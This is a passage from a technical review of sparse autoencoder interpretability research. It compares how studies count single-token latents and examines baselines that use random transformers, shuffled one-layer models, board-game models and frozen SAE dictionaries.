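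Cho and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that Llama's dictionaries lack token latents. The LlamaScope SAEs were trained as TopK SAEs and then converted to give each latent a fixed threshold, which changed the activation values used to calculate the gap ratio. Cho and colleagues therefore used a different method for their ablation experiments, decoder alignment, which needs no activation data. It compares each latent's decoder direction with the embedding of every token. A latent qualifies if its best match has a cosine similarity above 0.2 and exceeds the second-best match by a margin in the top 1% for its layer.

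With decoder alignment, Llama-3.1-8B has 2,872 single-token latents (0.27% of its latents) and Gemma-2-9B has 3,759 (0.55%). The gap between the two percentages shrinks from 46-fold to twofold. All 2,872 Llama latents fired on their expected token at least once in 4,096 test sequences, so LlamaScope does contain latents that respond to particular tokens.

With decoder alignment, the decline with model size also almost disappears, since the method selects 0.62% of latents in Gemma-2-2B. But it can never select more than 1% of a layer's latents, so it may hide large differences. In a comparison of eight types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, six scored between 0.92% and 0.99%. Cho and colleagues conclude that the choice of activation function makes little difference there, but the scores may be similar only because they are close to the 1% limit.

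The same ceiling affects the comparison of layers. In Gemma-2-2B, 3% of the single-token latents are in layer 0 and no layer has more than 6%, while in GPT-2, 91% are in layer 0. These figures don't show that the two models differ, because the GPT-2 counts come from activations and the Gemma counts come from decoder alignment, which takes at most the top 1% of each layer and so tends to spread its selections evenly.

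### Why the two studies disagree

At layer 8 of RES-JB, Dooms and Wilhelm labelled nine of the first 21 latents as responding to a single token. Cho and colleagues must be using a different definition, because theirs accepts only one latent in the whole layer, and that one would be very unlikely to fall among the first 21.

The gap ratio probably accounts for much of this. It requires the strongest activation to be well above the second strongest, even if both belong to forms of the same word. The "recipe" and "recipes" latent passes only if it responds clearly more to one form than to the other. A large gap alone isn't very distinctive, though. Cho and colleagues compared their threshold with randomly generated activation profiles, 1% of which had a gap of 0.77 or more. Their threshold of 0.3 is far below that, so the definition is strict because it combines all three conditions.

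Sets of tokens account for more of the difference. A latent for "weeks", "months" and "years" fails the purity test because no single word fills 60% of its top slots. Dooms and Wilhelm count it as a token latent because a list of tokens is enough to describe when it fires.

Each measure therefore answers a different question:

| Question | Measure | Result for RES-JB |
|---|---|---|
| Can a token on its own make the latent fire? | Bare-token test | 76% at layer 8 |
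| Do the same tokens activate it in longer text? | Comparison of bare tokens with longer prompts | About 50% at layer 8 for at least one token, 30% for the strongest |
| Does one whole word clearly dominate the latent? | Gap ratio, purity and complete word | 331 of 24,576 at layer 0, one at layer 8 |
| Would a person describe it as a word or set of words? | Labels by hand | 13 of 21 at layer 8 |
| Does it fire whenever the token occurs? | Share of a token's occurrences that activate the latent | Neither study reports this |

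The comparison with longer prompts is the most relevant result for the claim that latents only register the current token. But only the measurement missing from the last row could separate a latent that fires on every " the" from one that fires on " the" only in mathematical writing. Cho and colleagues' definition suits a different purpose, which was to compare the same word across SAEs. They needed to be confident which word each latent stands for, so it makes sense that they left out doubtful cases.

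### The effect of dictionary width

Larger dictionaries have more specific token latents. Dooms and Wilhelm ran their bare-token test on GPT-2 dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest had little room for latents that respond to only one token or a few. In medium-sized dictionaries, latents typically responded to several tokens, and in the largest they responded to specific tokens. This fits the prediction that related tokens share a latent until the dictionary has room to separate them.

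Cho and colleagues found the same tendency with their strict definition. Prevalence rose from 0.8% in a dictionary with four latents per dimension of the residual vector to 1.48% in one with 32. They describe prevalence as proportional to width to the power 0.3. Since prevalence is a share of the dictionary's latents, the number of single-token latents grows faster than the dictionary does. The wider dictionary is eight times as large and has about 15 times as many single-token latents by their counting rule.

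Width may also explain part of the decline in larger models. RES-JB has 32 latents per dimension, but the dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have about seven and five. If the same power law held for those models, their smaller relative width would reduce prevalence from 1.48% to about 0.9% and 0.8%. The reported figures are much lower, at 0.47% and 0.14%, so width alone doesn't explain the decline.

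A measure based on direction shows the opposite trend, with a lower share of token latents in larger dictionaries. In discussing their work, Dooms and Wilhelm reported that about 25% of latents in a dictionary with 64 latents per dimension had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.9 with some token's learned vector. In smaller dictionaries the share was as high as 66%. The smaller dictionaries also had fewer dead latents (latents that never fire), which raises their share of every kind of working latent.

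These results are compatible if large dictionaries split shared token latents into more specific ones and also add many latents of other kinds. The number of token-like latents can then rise even as their share falls. A quarter of the 64-fold dictionary is about 12,300 latents, whereas 66% of a 16-fold dictionary would be about 8,100. Dooms and Wilhelm also cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that the latents of large TopK SAEs form two clusters, and that the smaller one, about 25% of the total, fires more strongly on select tokens. The similar percentages suggest that the two groups could be the same kind of latent, but they come from different methods and may not be.

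### Labels from language models

Some recent work uses a language model to classify latents. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a procedure for 1,000 sampled latents. The model is given ten strong activations of a latent and looks for the best common explanation. A latent counts as semantic if one coherent concept or function best explains at least six of the examples and no surface rule is sufficient on its own. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, markup and local syntax, so the surface category is much broader than token latents and can include latents that depend on several words of context.

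In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to retrieval models, which turn queries and documents into vectors for search. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the models' final layer and had Gemini 3 Pro sort the latents into three types. About a third were lexical, responding to a word's surface form regardless of context. For example, one fires on "bridge" in the names of different bridges. About 10% were narrow semantic latents, which cover close synonyms or paraphrases. The rest were broad topical latents, such as one for archaeology and the ancient world.

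The lexical share is close to Dooms and Wilhelm's 35–45%, but this is weak support for their figure. Training for search may encourage a model to represent a text's topic at every token, which would produce more topical latents than in GPT-2. Clavié and colleagues checked 500 of Gemini's labels by hand and agreed with all of them. Their check shows that the labels looked right to a reader, but not that the "bridge" latent fires at every mention of a bridge.

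They also found that a few latents fire very often and many fire rarely, roughly following Zipf's law, as words do. Most of these latents are topical, so a word-like frequency distribution is not evidence that latents stand for words. The boundary between the types is partly a matter of convention. Clavié and colleagues classify a latent for "buy", "bought" and "purchase" as narrow semantic, while Dooms and Wilhelm would probably have called it a collection of unigrams.

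## SAEs trained on transformers with random weights

A latent for "bridge" can pass every test behind these counts even if the model has learned nothing about bridges, because the word is in the input. Researchers can find out what the model's training contributes by training the same kind of SAE on a network with random weights and comparing the results. Bricken and colleagues did this for a one-layer model in 2023. Heap and colleagues did it for complete transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They released the first version of their paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then revised and retitled it for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

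### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used five sizes of Pythia, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on five versions of the model:

- The trained model.
- The step-0 model, which is the same network before its first training update.
- A fully redrawn model, in which random numbers from a Gaussian distribution replace every weight, including the embedding table.
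- A partly redrawn model, which keeps the trained embedding table and has random weights everywhere else.
- A noise control, in which every occurrence of a token enters the model as a fresh random vector, so that two occurrences of " recipe" start from vectors with nothing in common.

The step-0 model and the two redrawn models have learned nothing in their layers, but they still convert a given token into the same starting vector every time. Only the noise control gives the same token different starting vectors.

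Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per position and 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, trained on 100 million tokens of text. That gives 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest dictionary has about five latents per token and the smallest has fewer than one. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B score the latents' descriptions by fuzzing and detection.

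Explained variance is meaningful for all five versions, but loss recovered is not, because it divides by $L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}$. A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. An untrained model has a loss close to that, and zeroing its activations barely changes it. The denominator is then almost zero, so the ratio can take nearly any value, including negative ones. A redrawn model can do worse than uniform guessing if it puts high probability on arbitrary tokens, and zeroing its activations might then improve its predictions.

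### Nearly identical scores

At 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and randomised models had almost the same interpretability scores. The scores differed more in the smaller models, although Heap and colleagues still describe them as similar. Explained variance was also similar in many settings. The noise control scored close to 0.5, which is chance level.

An appendix allows a closer look at the largest model. It gives the fuzzing scores of two randomly sampled latents from every fourth layer of each version, which makes 16 latents per version. Their averages are:

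| Version of Pythia-6.9B | All 16 latents | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Fully redrawn | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Partly redrawn (trained embeddings) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With so few latents, each average in the first column has a standard error of up to about 0.03, so the four versions other than the control are indistinguishable. In the later layers, the trained latents surprisingly average 0.79, below the 0.88 average for the 24 latents from the three randomised versions, so choosing the higher-scoring dictionaries would not have identified the one from the trained model. This gap is about twice its standard error, so it is only suggestive.

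Heap and colleagues checked whether their choice of settings could explain the similarity. They repeated the comparison with five random seeds, but only for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. This was probably because of computing time, since each version of the largest model took about 70 hours on one GPU, compared with about one hour for the smallest. They also trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for the 70-million and 410-million models, and saw the same overall pattern. In the 160-million model, the ordering of the versions stayed the same for dictionaries with 16 to 128 latents per dimension and for 16 to 32 active latents.

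In one of these checks, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs and recovered clearly less of the trained model's loss, but their latents were about as interpretable. An SAE can therefore miss much of what is in the activations and still get a similar average interpretability score.

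A low average score can still reveal a badly undertrained SAE, at least in later layers. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for the same model on only one million tokens, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell sharply with depth.

The scores of individual latents can be misleading too, because a latent can score near 1 even when its description doesn't fit its most prominent trigger. One latent from layer 16 of the fully redrawn model has a fuzzing score of 0.946 and the description "Polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication". All five examples printed beside it contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". The explainer may have been given other examples in which the latent fired on a word of thanks, since latents in random networks often respond to several unrelated tokens.

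### What the noise control removes

The word " vegetables" enters the random network as the same vector every time, even though the network has not learned what it means. The layers transform that vector with fixed weights, so the results are similar wherever the word occurs, and the SAE can assign a latent to this recurring pattern. A latent that tracks one word then scores well for the same reason as the recipe latent. The appendix contains such a latent for " vegetables", from layer 24 of the fully redrawn model. It is described as the word "vegetables" appearing consistently, and it scores 0.960.

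In the noise control, " vegetables" is given a different vector each time it appears, so the SAE has nothing to associate with the word. The score falls to chance, even though the text, SAE settings, explainer and scorer are the same as before. This rules out the possibility that the main result comes from language models making up plausible descriptions and then rating them as accurate. The descriptions of control latents sound vaguely plausible ("Prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions"), but they don't predict where the latents fire.

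A random network with consistent token vectors therefore has most of what it needs for a high score. However, the noise control doesn't show that the current token is the cause, because replacing every embedding with noise also removes the information about earlier tokens. A more specific control would replace only the context or only the current token's vector. The evidence that the current token matters most in the random networks comes from examining what their latents respond to.

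Even when the input is noise, the activation at the first position of a text may also differ from later ones, because there are no earlier positions to attend to. Both control latents printed for layer 28 seem to respond to this difference, since all ten of their examples come from the opening of a text. The explainer described one as responding to punctuation, function words and determiners, and the other to tokens of various parts of speech. Their scores were 0.44 and 0.51. If these latents do respond to position, they have a definite trigger that the explainer missed because it focused on the words. A score near chance is therefore weak evidence that a latent responds to nothing in particular.

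### How widely latents spread over tokens

Because average scores can't distinguish the trained model from the random ones, Heap and colleagues also measured token distribution entropy, which rises with depth in trained models but not in randomised ones.

The difference is large even among the few latents in the appendix. The entropies there are apparently rescaled, since control latents that fire on many unrelated tokens have values of only about 0.55, which is far too low for bits. Trained latents average 0.14 in layers 0–12 and 0.52 in layers 16–28. The three randomised versions have averages ranging from 0.08 to 0.16 in the earlier layers and from 0.07 to 0.09 in the later ones. In layers 16–28 the two groups don't overlap. The lowest entropy among the eight trained latents is 0.41, and the highest among the 24 randomised latents is 0.16.

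Entropy can't serve as a quality score on its own, because the noise control also has high values, averaging 0.54. A latent that fires on many tokens may represent something abstract, or it may represent nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted each latent's entropy against its fuzzing score for the largest model:

- In the noise control, entropy is high, scores are low, and the two are unrelated.
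- In the randomised models, scores fall as entropy rises. The latents that score well are mostly those that fire on very few tokens.
- In the trained model, this relationship is weaker, and some latents have both high entropy and a high score.

A random network doesn't produce the latents in that last group. One example, from layer 16 of the trained model, has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.957. According to its description, it responds to numbers used as identifiers in formal documents. The printed examples suggest something narrower, since at least four of the five contain a European street address, and the number is the house number ("Seepromenade 5", "Hallenbadweg 4"). Another, from layer 20, has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.900. Its description mentions only the first parts of surnames, but the examples are all about people in film and television, including Lena Dunham, Angelina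 Jolie and Olivia Colman. Each latent's examples show varied tokens in a single kind of setting.

Two latents from these models respond to a word's spelling regardless of what the word refers to. In layer 12 of the step-0 model, a latent fires on " trainers". Its three strongest examples are about coaches at a tennis club, devices for practising medical procedures, and running shoes, and its activation is between 13.0 and 13.1 in all three. In layer 20 of the fully redrawn model, a latent for "Stark" responds to Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the fictional Tony Stark.

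When a latent in a random network responds to several tokens, the tokens are usually unrelated. In the fully redrawn model, one latent is described as responding to "audio" and "laid", and another to "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". The partly redrawn model, which keeps the trained embeddings, has at least one latent that seems to respond to several forms of one word. It fires in phrases such as "Queen Mother", "Mothers' Day" and "mother's Day". This would be expected if related tokens still start from similar vectors, although a single latent is weak evidence.

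The difference in entropy also helps explain how the average scores can match even though the latents are very different. The random networks have many token latents, which are easy to describe. The trained model has token latents in its early layers and broader latents later on, and some of these are hard to describe in a sentence. In the appendix, one late-layer latent has the description "Nouns or words that represent general concepts, objects, or categories" and a score of only 0.625.

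However, a latent with low entropy can still depend on context, as the apostrophe latents show, so the entropy comparison probably understates how many of the trained model's latents depend on context.

### Why random networks have structure for an SAE to find

Heap and colleagues consider several reasons why SAEs find interpretable latents in random networks. One is that text is already sparse, in the sense that any passage contains only a few of the many things that a passage could contain, and random layers may preserve this sparsity. For a linear layer the argument takes only a few steps. Suppose an activation is a sum of directions $d_i$, only a few of which are present at a time:

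$$x = \sum_i s_i\, d_i = D s$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and most entries of $s$ are zero. Multiplying $x$ by any weight matrix $A$ gives

$$A x = \sum_i s_i\, (A d_i) = (A D)\, s$$

The coefficients $s$ haven't changed, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input, and a decoder with the new directions $A d_i$ can reconstruct it from the same code.

An SAE must also be able to tell the new directions apart, and a random matrix usually allows this. If $A$ has $m$ rows and independent normal entries with mean zero and variance $1/m$, then for any two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one,

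$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle Au, Av\rangle\big] = \langle u, v\rangle, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \langle u, v\rangle^2}{m}}$$

The residual stream of the largest Pythia model has 4,096 dimensions. With $m = 4{,}096$, two perpendicular directions have an inner product of about 0.016 in magnitude after the multiplication, so they are still nearly perpendicular. With 512 dimensions, as in the smallest model, the magnitude is about 0.044.

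Token identity is the simplest case. The embedding lookup is a linear map applied to a vector $s$ that has a 1 at the current token's vocabulary index and zeros elsewhere, which is as sparse as an input can be. This case doesn't require the layers to be linear, because any fixed function of a token's embedding gives the same result each time. Linearity matters only when properties occur together and the SAE has to recognise each one within a sum.

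Attention in a random transformer mixes in information from earlier tokens, but it may do little to obscure the current one. If a random attention layer weights all earlier positions about equally, it adds roughly the average of their vectors, and the average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is only a tenth as long as each of them. The current token's own vector, which the residual stream carries forward whole, would then be much larger than what attention adds. This would explain why even layer 28 of a random network has latents for single words, though Heap and colleagues did not test attention separately.

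They did test whether random feed-forward layers make activations sparser. They generated artificial data from 512 directions in a space of 256 dimensions, with five directions active on average, following a design by Sharkey and colleagues from 2022. Packing more directions into a space than it has dimensions is called superposition. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on 10,000 such points and measured how well the decoder recovered the true directions, using the mean max cosine similarity:

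$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512} \max_j\, \cos(d_i, w_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. For each true direction, the formula takes the closest latent, and then it averages these similarities. For a certain range of penalties, and with enough latents, the SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly.

Heap and colleagues then passed the data through a randomly initialised network with two layers and a ReLU between them, and trained SAEs on the output. Nobody knows the true directions of that output, so they used a less direct measure, the amount of variance an SAE can explain at a given level of sparsity. As a baseline, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the artificial data.

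The superposed data was much easier to encode sparsely than the noise before passing through the random network, but only slightly easier afterward. Heap and colleagues conclude that random feed-forward layers produce fairly sparse outputs regardless of their input.

They repeated the test on real word vectors from GloVe, published in 2014, which represent words by how often they occur near each other. The GloVe vectors were easier to encode than matching noise, but the margin was smaller than for the artificial data. Both the word vectors and the noise became easier to encode after passing through the random network.

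These experiments show that a random layer can make activations easier for an SAE to encode, but they don't explain the interpretability scores. If Gaussian noise becomes almost as easy to encode as structured data, ease of encoding isn't evidence that the latents are meaningful. The noise control supports this, since its latents score no better than chance. The toy network is also much simpler than a transformer, with no attention or residual stream, and Heap and colleagues used a single random seed for the word vectors.

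Superposition in the embeddings is an even less likely explanation. The step-0 and fully redrawn models score as high as the partly redrawn model, even though their embedding tables are random and contain no learned relationships between words. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, whereas trained embeddings place related words close together, so an SAE may more easily give single tokens their own latents in a random model.

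The simplest explanation is therefore the best supported. Each token has a consistent vector, the random layers keep it recognisable, and the scoring method gives high scores to latents that activate on a particular word.

### From interpretable latents to insufficient metrics

The two versions of the paper report largely the same result but emphasise different things. The original version treats the automated score as a measure of interpretability. Its title claims that SAEs can interpret random transformers, and its conclusion calls the latents of randomised and trained models "approximately equally interpretable". The new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is about the score itself. The new abstract limits the finding to "many settings" and calls the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies" for understanding a model's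 mechanisms.

In their original conclusion, Heap and colleagues already cautioned that interpretable latents don't necessarily reveal a model's computational structure, and that current evaluations might not capture how abstract a latent is. They also recommended random networks as a routine control. In the revision, they make these points their main message and call for measures aimed specifically at abstractness.

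The new framing fits the evidence better than "equally interpretable", which could suggest that the two kinds of dictionary are equally informative. The entropy results contradict that reading, and Heap and colleagues expressly reject it. They write that aggregate scores hide differences between trained and randomised models, and that only transformers trained on natural language produce the more complex semantic latents. They conclude that a high average score can't establish that an SAE has recovered something the model learned, but they don't claim that SAEs never do.

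A random network's activations encode the current token, so an SAE that assigns a latent to " vegetables" is detecting real information rather than malfunctioning. Since such latents appear even when the network is untrained, the result supports the view that token latents reflect the input and aren't mere artifacts of SAE training.

Randomising the language model's weights tests only one part of the procedure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises parts of the SAE instead, and reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Together with the random-transformer result, this means that an average score of 0.87 would not be surprising even if either the language model or much of the dictionary were random.

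Heap and colleagues compared populations of latents and did not pair each latent in the trained model with its nearest equivalent in a model with random weights, so their results are less conclusive about individual latents. Still, the results make it likely that a latent for " recipe" would have such an equivalent and that the latent for house numbers would not.

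## Other baselines: one-layer models, board games and frozen dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained network with a random one and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce. They based this conclusion on evidence other than the automated scores, which were no higher for the trained network; the random one even had the higher median. Their conclusion therefore does not necessarily conflict with the near-identical scores that Heap and colleagues later found for trained and random networks in many Pythia models.

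### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues' model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons, and the SAE takes the outputs of those neurons as input, not the residual stream. To make the random version, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of the trained model. Each matrix has the same values in both versions, so a difference between the two dictionaries can't come from, say, one version having a few unusually large weights.

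The random network's dictionary had many latents for single tokens, including "span", "file", "." and "nature". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as LaTeX or code. Bricken and colleagues could not find interpretations of these that made much sense.

They compared the two dictionaries in three ways:

- **Predicting activations.** Claude 2 wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict activations on up to 60 short snippets. The random network had the higher median score.
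- **Predicting effects on the output.** Claude saw a mixture of random tokens and tokens that the latent makes more likely, and judged from the description which ones could plausibly come next. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, or chance, for the random one.
- **Human ratings.** One of the researchers rated latents on a 14-point scale without knowing where they came from. The trained network's latents did better.

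Bricken and colleagues traced the first result to single-token latents, which they defined as latents where the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from the latent's strongest range. The random network had more of these latents, and they were purer, with some firing on the same token even at their weakest. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the random network scored about as low as individual neurons.

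The choice of snippets probably added to the random network's advantage. Twenty of the 60 showed the latent's top tokens in other contexts, which penalises descriptions that leave out the context. These snippets are easy to score for a latent that fires on every "file", but harder for one that fires on "the" only in mathematics, because the scorer has to judge every "the" by its surroundings.

The other two comparisons are weaker evidence that the trained network's activations are richer. A network with shuffled weights has random output weights, so its latents can't promote sensible next tokens, however clear their triggers are. The 50% accuracy therefore shows that the trained network learned how to use its activations, but not that the activations themselves are richer. The human ratings have the same problem to a lesser degree, because three of the 14 points depend on effects on the output.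 Even a perfectly clear latent in the random network would score only about 11. The best evidence for richer activations is the gap that remains when the single-token latents are excluded.

### What an average score can hide

A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made a similar argument about the Pythia results, saying that the scores are probably similar because SAEs trained on random networks still have single-token latents, which are the easiest to explain.

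Suppose, for example, that single-token latents score 0.9 in both the random and the trained network. In the random network they make up 60% of the dictionary and the other latents score 0.2, so the average is 0.62. In the trained network they make up 20% and the other latents score 0.55, so the average is also 0.62. The averages are equal even though the trained network's other latents, which make up most of its dictionary, score much higher than the random network's.

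The entropy measurements by Heap and colleagues mostly support this explanation, although "single-token" is a little too strict a label for latents in the random networks, since some respond to several unrelated words.

The reply's example of something a random network lacks is a latent, from the contributor's earlier work, that responds to a token's position in the text. Such a latent would have high entropy because it fires on whatever token is in that position. But position is also part of the input. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position even before training, so an SAE could find a latent for, say, the first position in an untrained copy. A latent that covers a range of neighbouring positions would be better evidence of learning, because the untrained vectors for those positions are unrelated. High entropy rules out a simple token latent, but some high-entropy latents may still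 reflect the input rather than anything the model has learned.

### Board games

Automated scoring credits any trigger that is easy to describe. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, instead decided in advance what a good dictionary should contain. They used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The models receive only lists of moves, and earlier work had shown that they work out the board position from these.

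Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs each for chess and Othello, on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. They looked for latents that match facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts (12 piece types on 64 squares), and Othello has 128.

Two measures summarise the match. Both use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (how often the fact is true when the latent fires) and recall $R$ (how often the latent fires when the fact is true):

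$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Coverage takes the latent with the best F1 score for each fact and averages these scores over all facts. Board reconstruction tests the dictionary as a whole. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every latent that indicates some fact with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they use these latents to predict the full board and compute the F1 score of the prediction. For comparison, they also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from the correct answers. The best results were:

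| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The chess score of 0.85 has to come from context, because the current token is the same at every position tested. The chess model reads one character at a time, and Karvonen explains in a post about the work, *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, that the researchers took its activations only at the full stops before White's moves. A latent that depended only on the current token would fire at all of these positions or at none, so it could not be used to distinguish one board from another.

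Position in the text could still reveal much of the board, because early in a game most pieces are on their starting squares. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left those pieces out. An SAE on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to track the board, scores 0.52 when they are included and 0.01, the same as for the random network, when they are left out.

In Othello, the current token does carry information, because it is the square just played. A latent for that token identifies one disc with perfect precision. With $n$ discs on the board, its recall is $1/n$ and its F1 score is $2/(n+1)$. Averaged over boards with 5 to 64 discs, F1 is about 0.08, the same as the random network's score. The match may be a coincidence, but token latents alone could account for the random network's result.

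Coverage is a weaker test in Othello. A given square holds a given player's disc roughly a quarter of the time, so a latent that fired at every position would have an F1 score of about 0.4, not far below the trained network's 0.52.

These results show that SAEs can find context-dependent latents that training has produced, but not how common they are, because both measures depend only on the useful latents. Karvonen and colleagues note that many of their latents reflect surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens. Their dictionaries had 4,096 or 8,192 latents, so one could get a perfect chess score and still contain thousands of token latents.

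### Why the comparisons seem to disagree

Model size is a possible explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results. The scores of trained and random Pythia models differed more in the smaller models, yet the random network had the higher automated score in the one-layer model, which is smaller still. Random weights also made a very large difference in the board-game models, even though their residual stream has 512 dimensions, the same as the smallest Pythia model.

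The kind of data matters more. In English text, the current word is informative and easy to describe, and even a random network preserves it. At a full stop in a chess transcript, the current token carries no information about the board, and a network has to combine many earlier moves to compute where the pieces are. Karvonen warns that lessons from board games may not transfer to language models.

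The type of score is probably the main reason, because each study's outcome depends on whether a latent for a single token can do well. Such a latent can do well on the automated scores but has little chance of doing so on the board-game measures. One way to test this would be to give the chess dictionaries automated interpretability scores, which Karvonen and colleagues did not report. A random chess network should have latents for individual characters, which would probably score well.

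### Freezing part of the dictionary

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which Anton Korznikov and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps the language model intact and randomises the SAE instead. It compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder is free to learn when the latent fires.
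- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Training can only adjust its threshold and its decoder direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder is free.

Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen version after observing an SAE during ordinary training. Its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. They suspected that SAEs get most of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to random directions.

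Their main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They scored interpretability by detection, with 100 text sequences per latent. Accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so this version did much worse than the ordinary SAE.

Sparse probing looks for the single latent that best identifies a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and measures how accurately it classifies examples. Causal editing tests whether latents can change one fact without changing others. For instance, the researchers transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score is the average of success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the second.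 With about 160 active latents, the results were:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract states that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and similar interpretability scores. But it uses the best baseline for each measure: 0.69 is the frozen decoder's probing score and 0.73 is the soft-frozen decoder's editing score. Neither baseline does as well as fully trained SAEs on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the comparison with three seeds, two types of SAE and three layers from two models. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20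 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance.

Some of the similar editing scores mean very little, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5. It fails completely at the first half of the task and succeeds completely at the second. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version, including the ordinary SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, but scored 0.485 on editing. Only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B gives a meaningful comparison, and there the frozen decoder scored 0.55, close to the 0.5 for changing nothing.

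The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. For the frozen decoder, the main results use random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so the directions already reflect how the model's activations vary. The soft-frozen decoder has considerable room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within the permitted distance of a given feature. But a latent doesn't have to line up that closely to be useful. If its starting direction is $w_0$ and the feature is a perpendicular direction $u$, the constraint allows

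$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

A stricter limit partly answers this objection. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the possible alignment with a perpendicular feature to 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. Good scores on these tests therefore don't require decoder directions that closely match what the model represents.

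### Recovering known directions

Nobody has a complete list of the directions an SAE should find in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so it had a latent available for each direction.

In the more realistic version of the test, some directions were active thousands of times as often as others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all among the most frequent. TopK, the type that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%.

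High explained variance and poor recovery can go together because a few directions account for most of the variance. At the frequencies used in the test, the most common 8% of directions contribute about 55% of it. The result fits the prediction that SAEs learn frequent components first. But a shortage of latents can't be why the SAEs missed the rare directions, because they had enough latents for those too.

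Recovery depends on the type of autoencoder as well as on how often each direction occurs. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input. This advantage did not carry over to real activations, where the frozen versions of TopK were again competitive.

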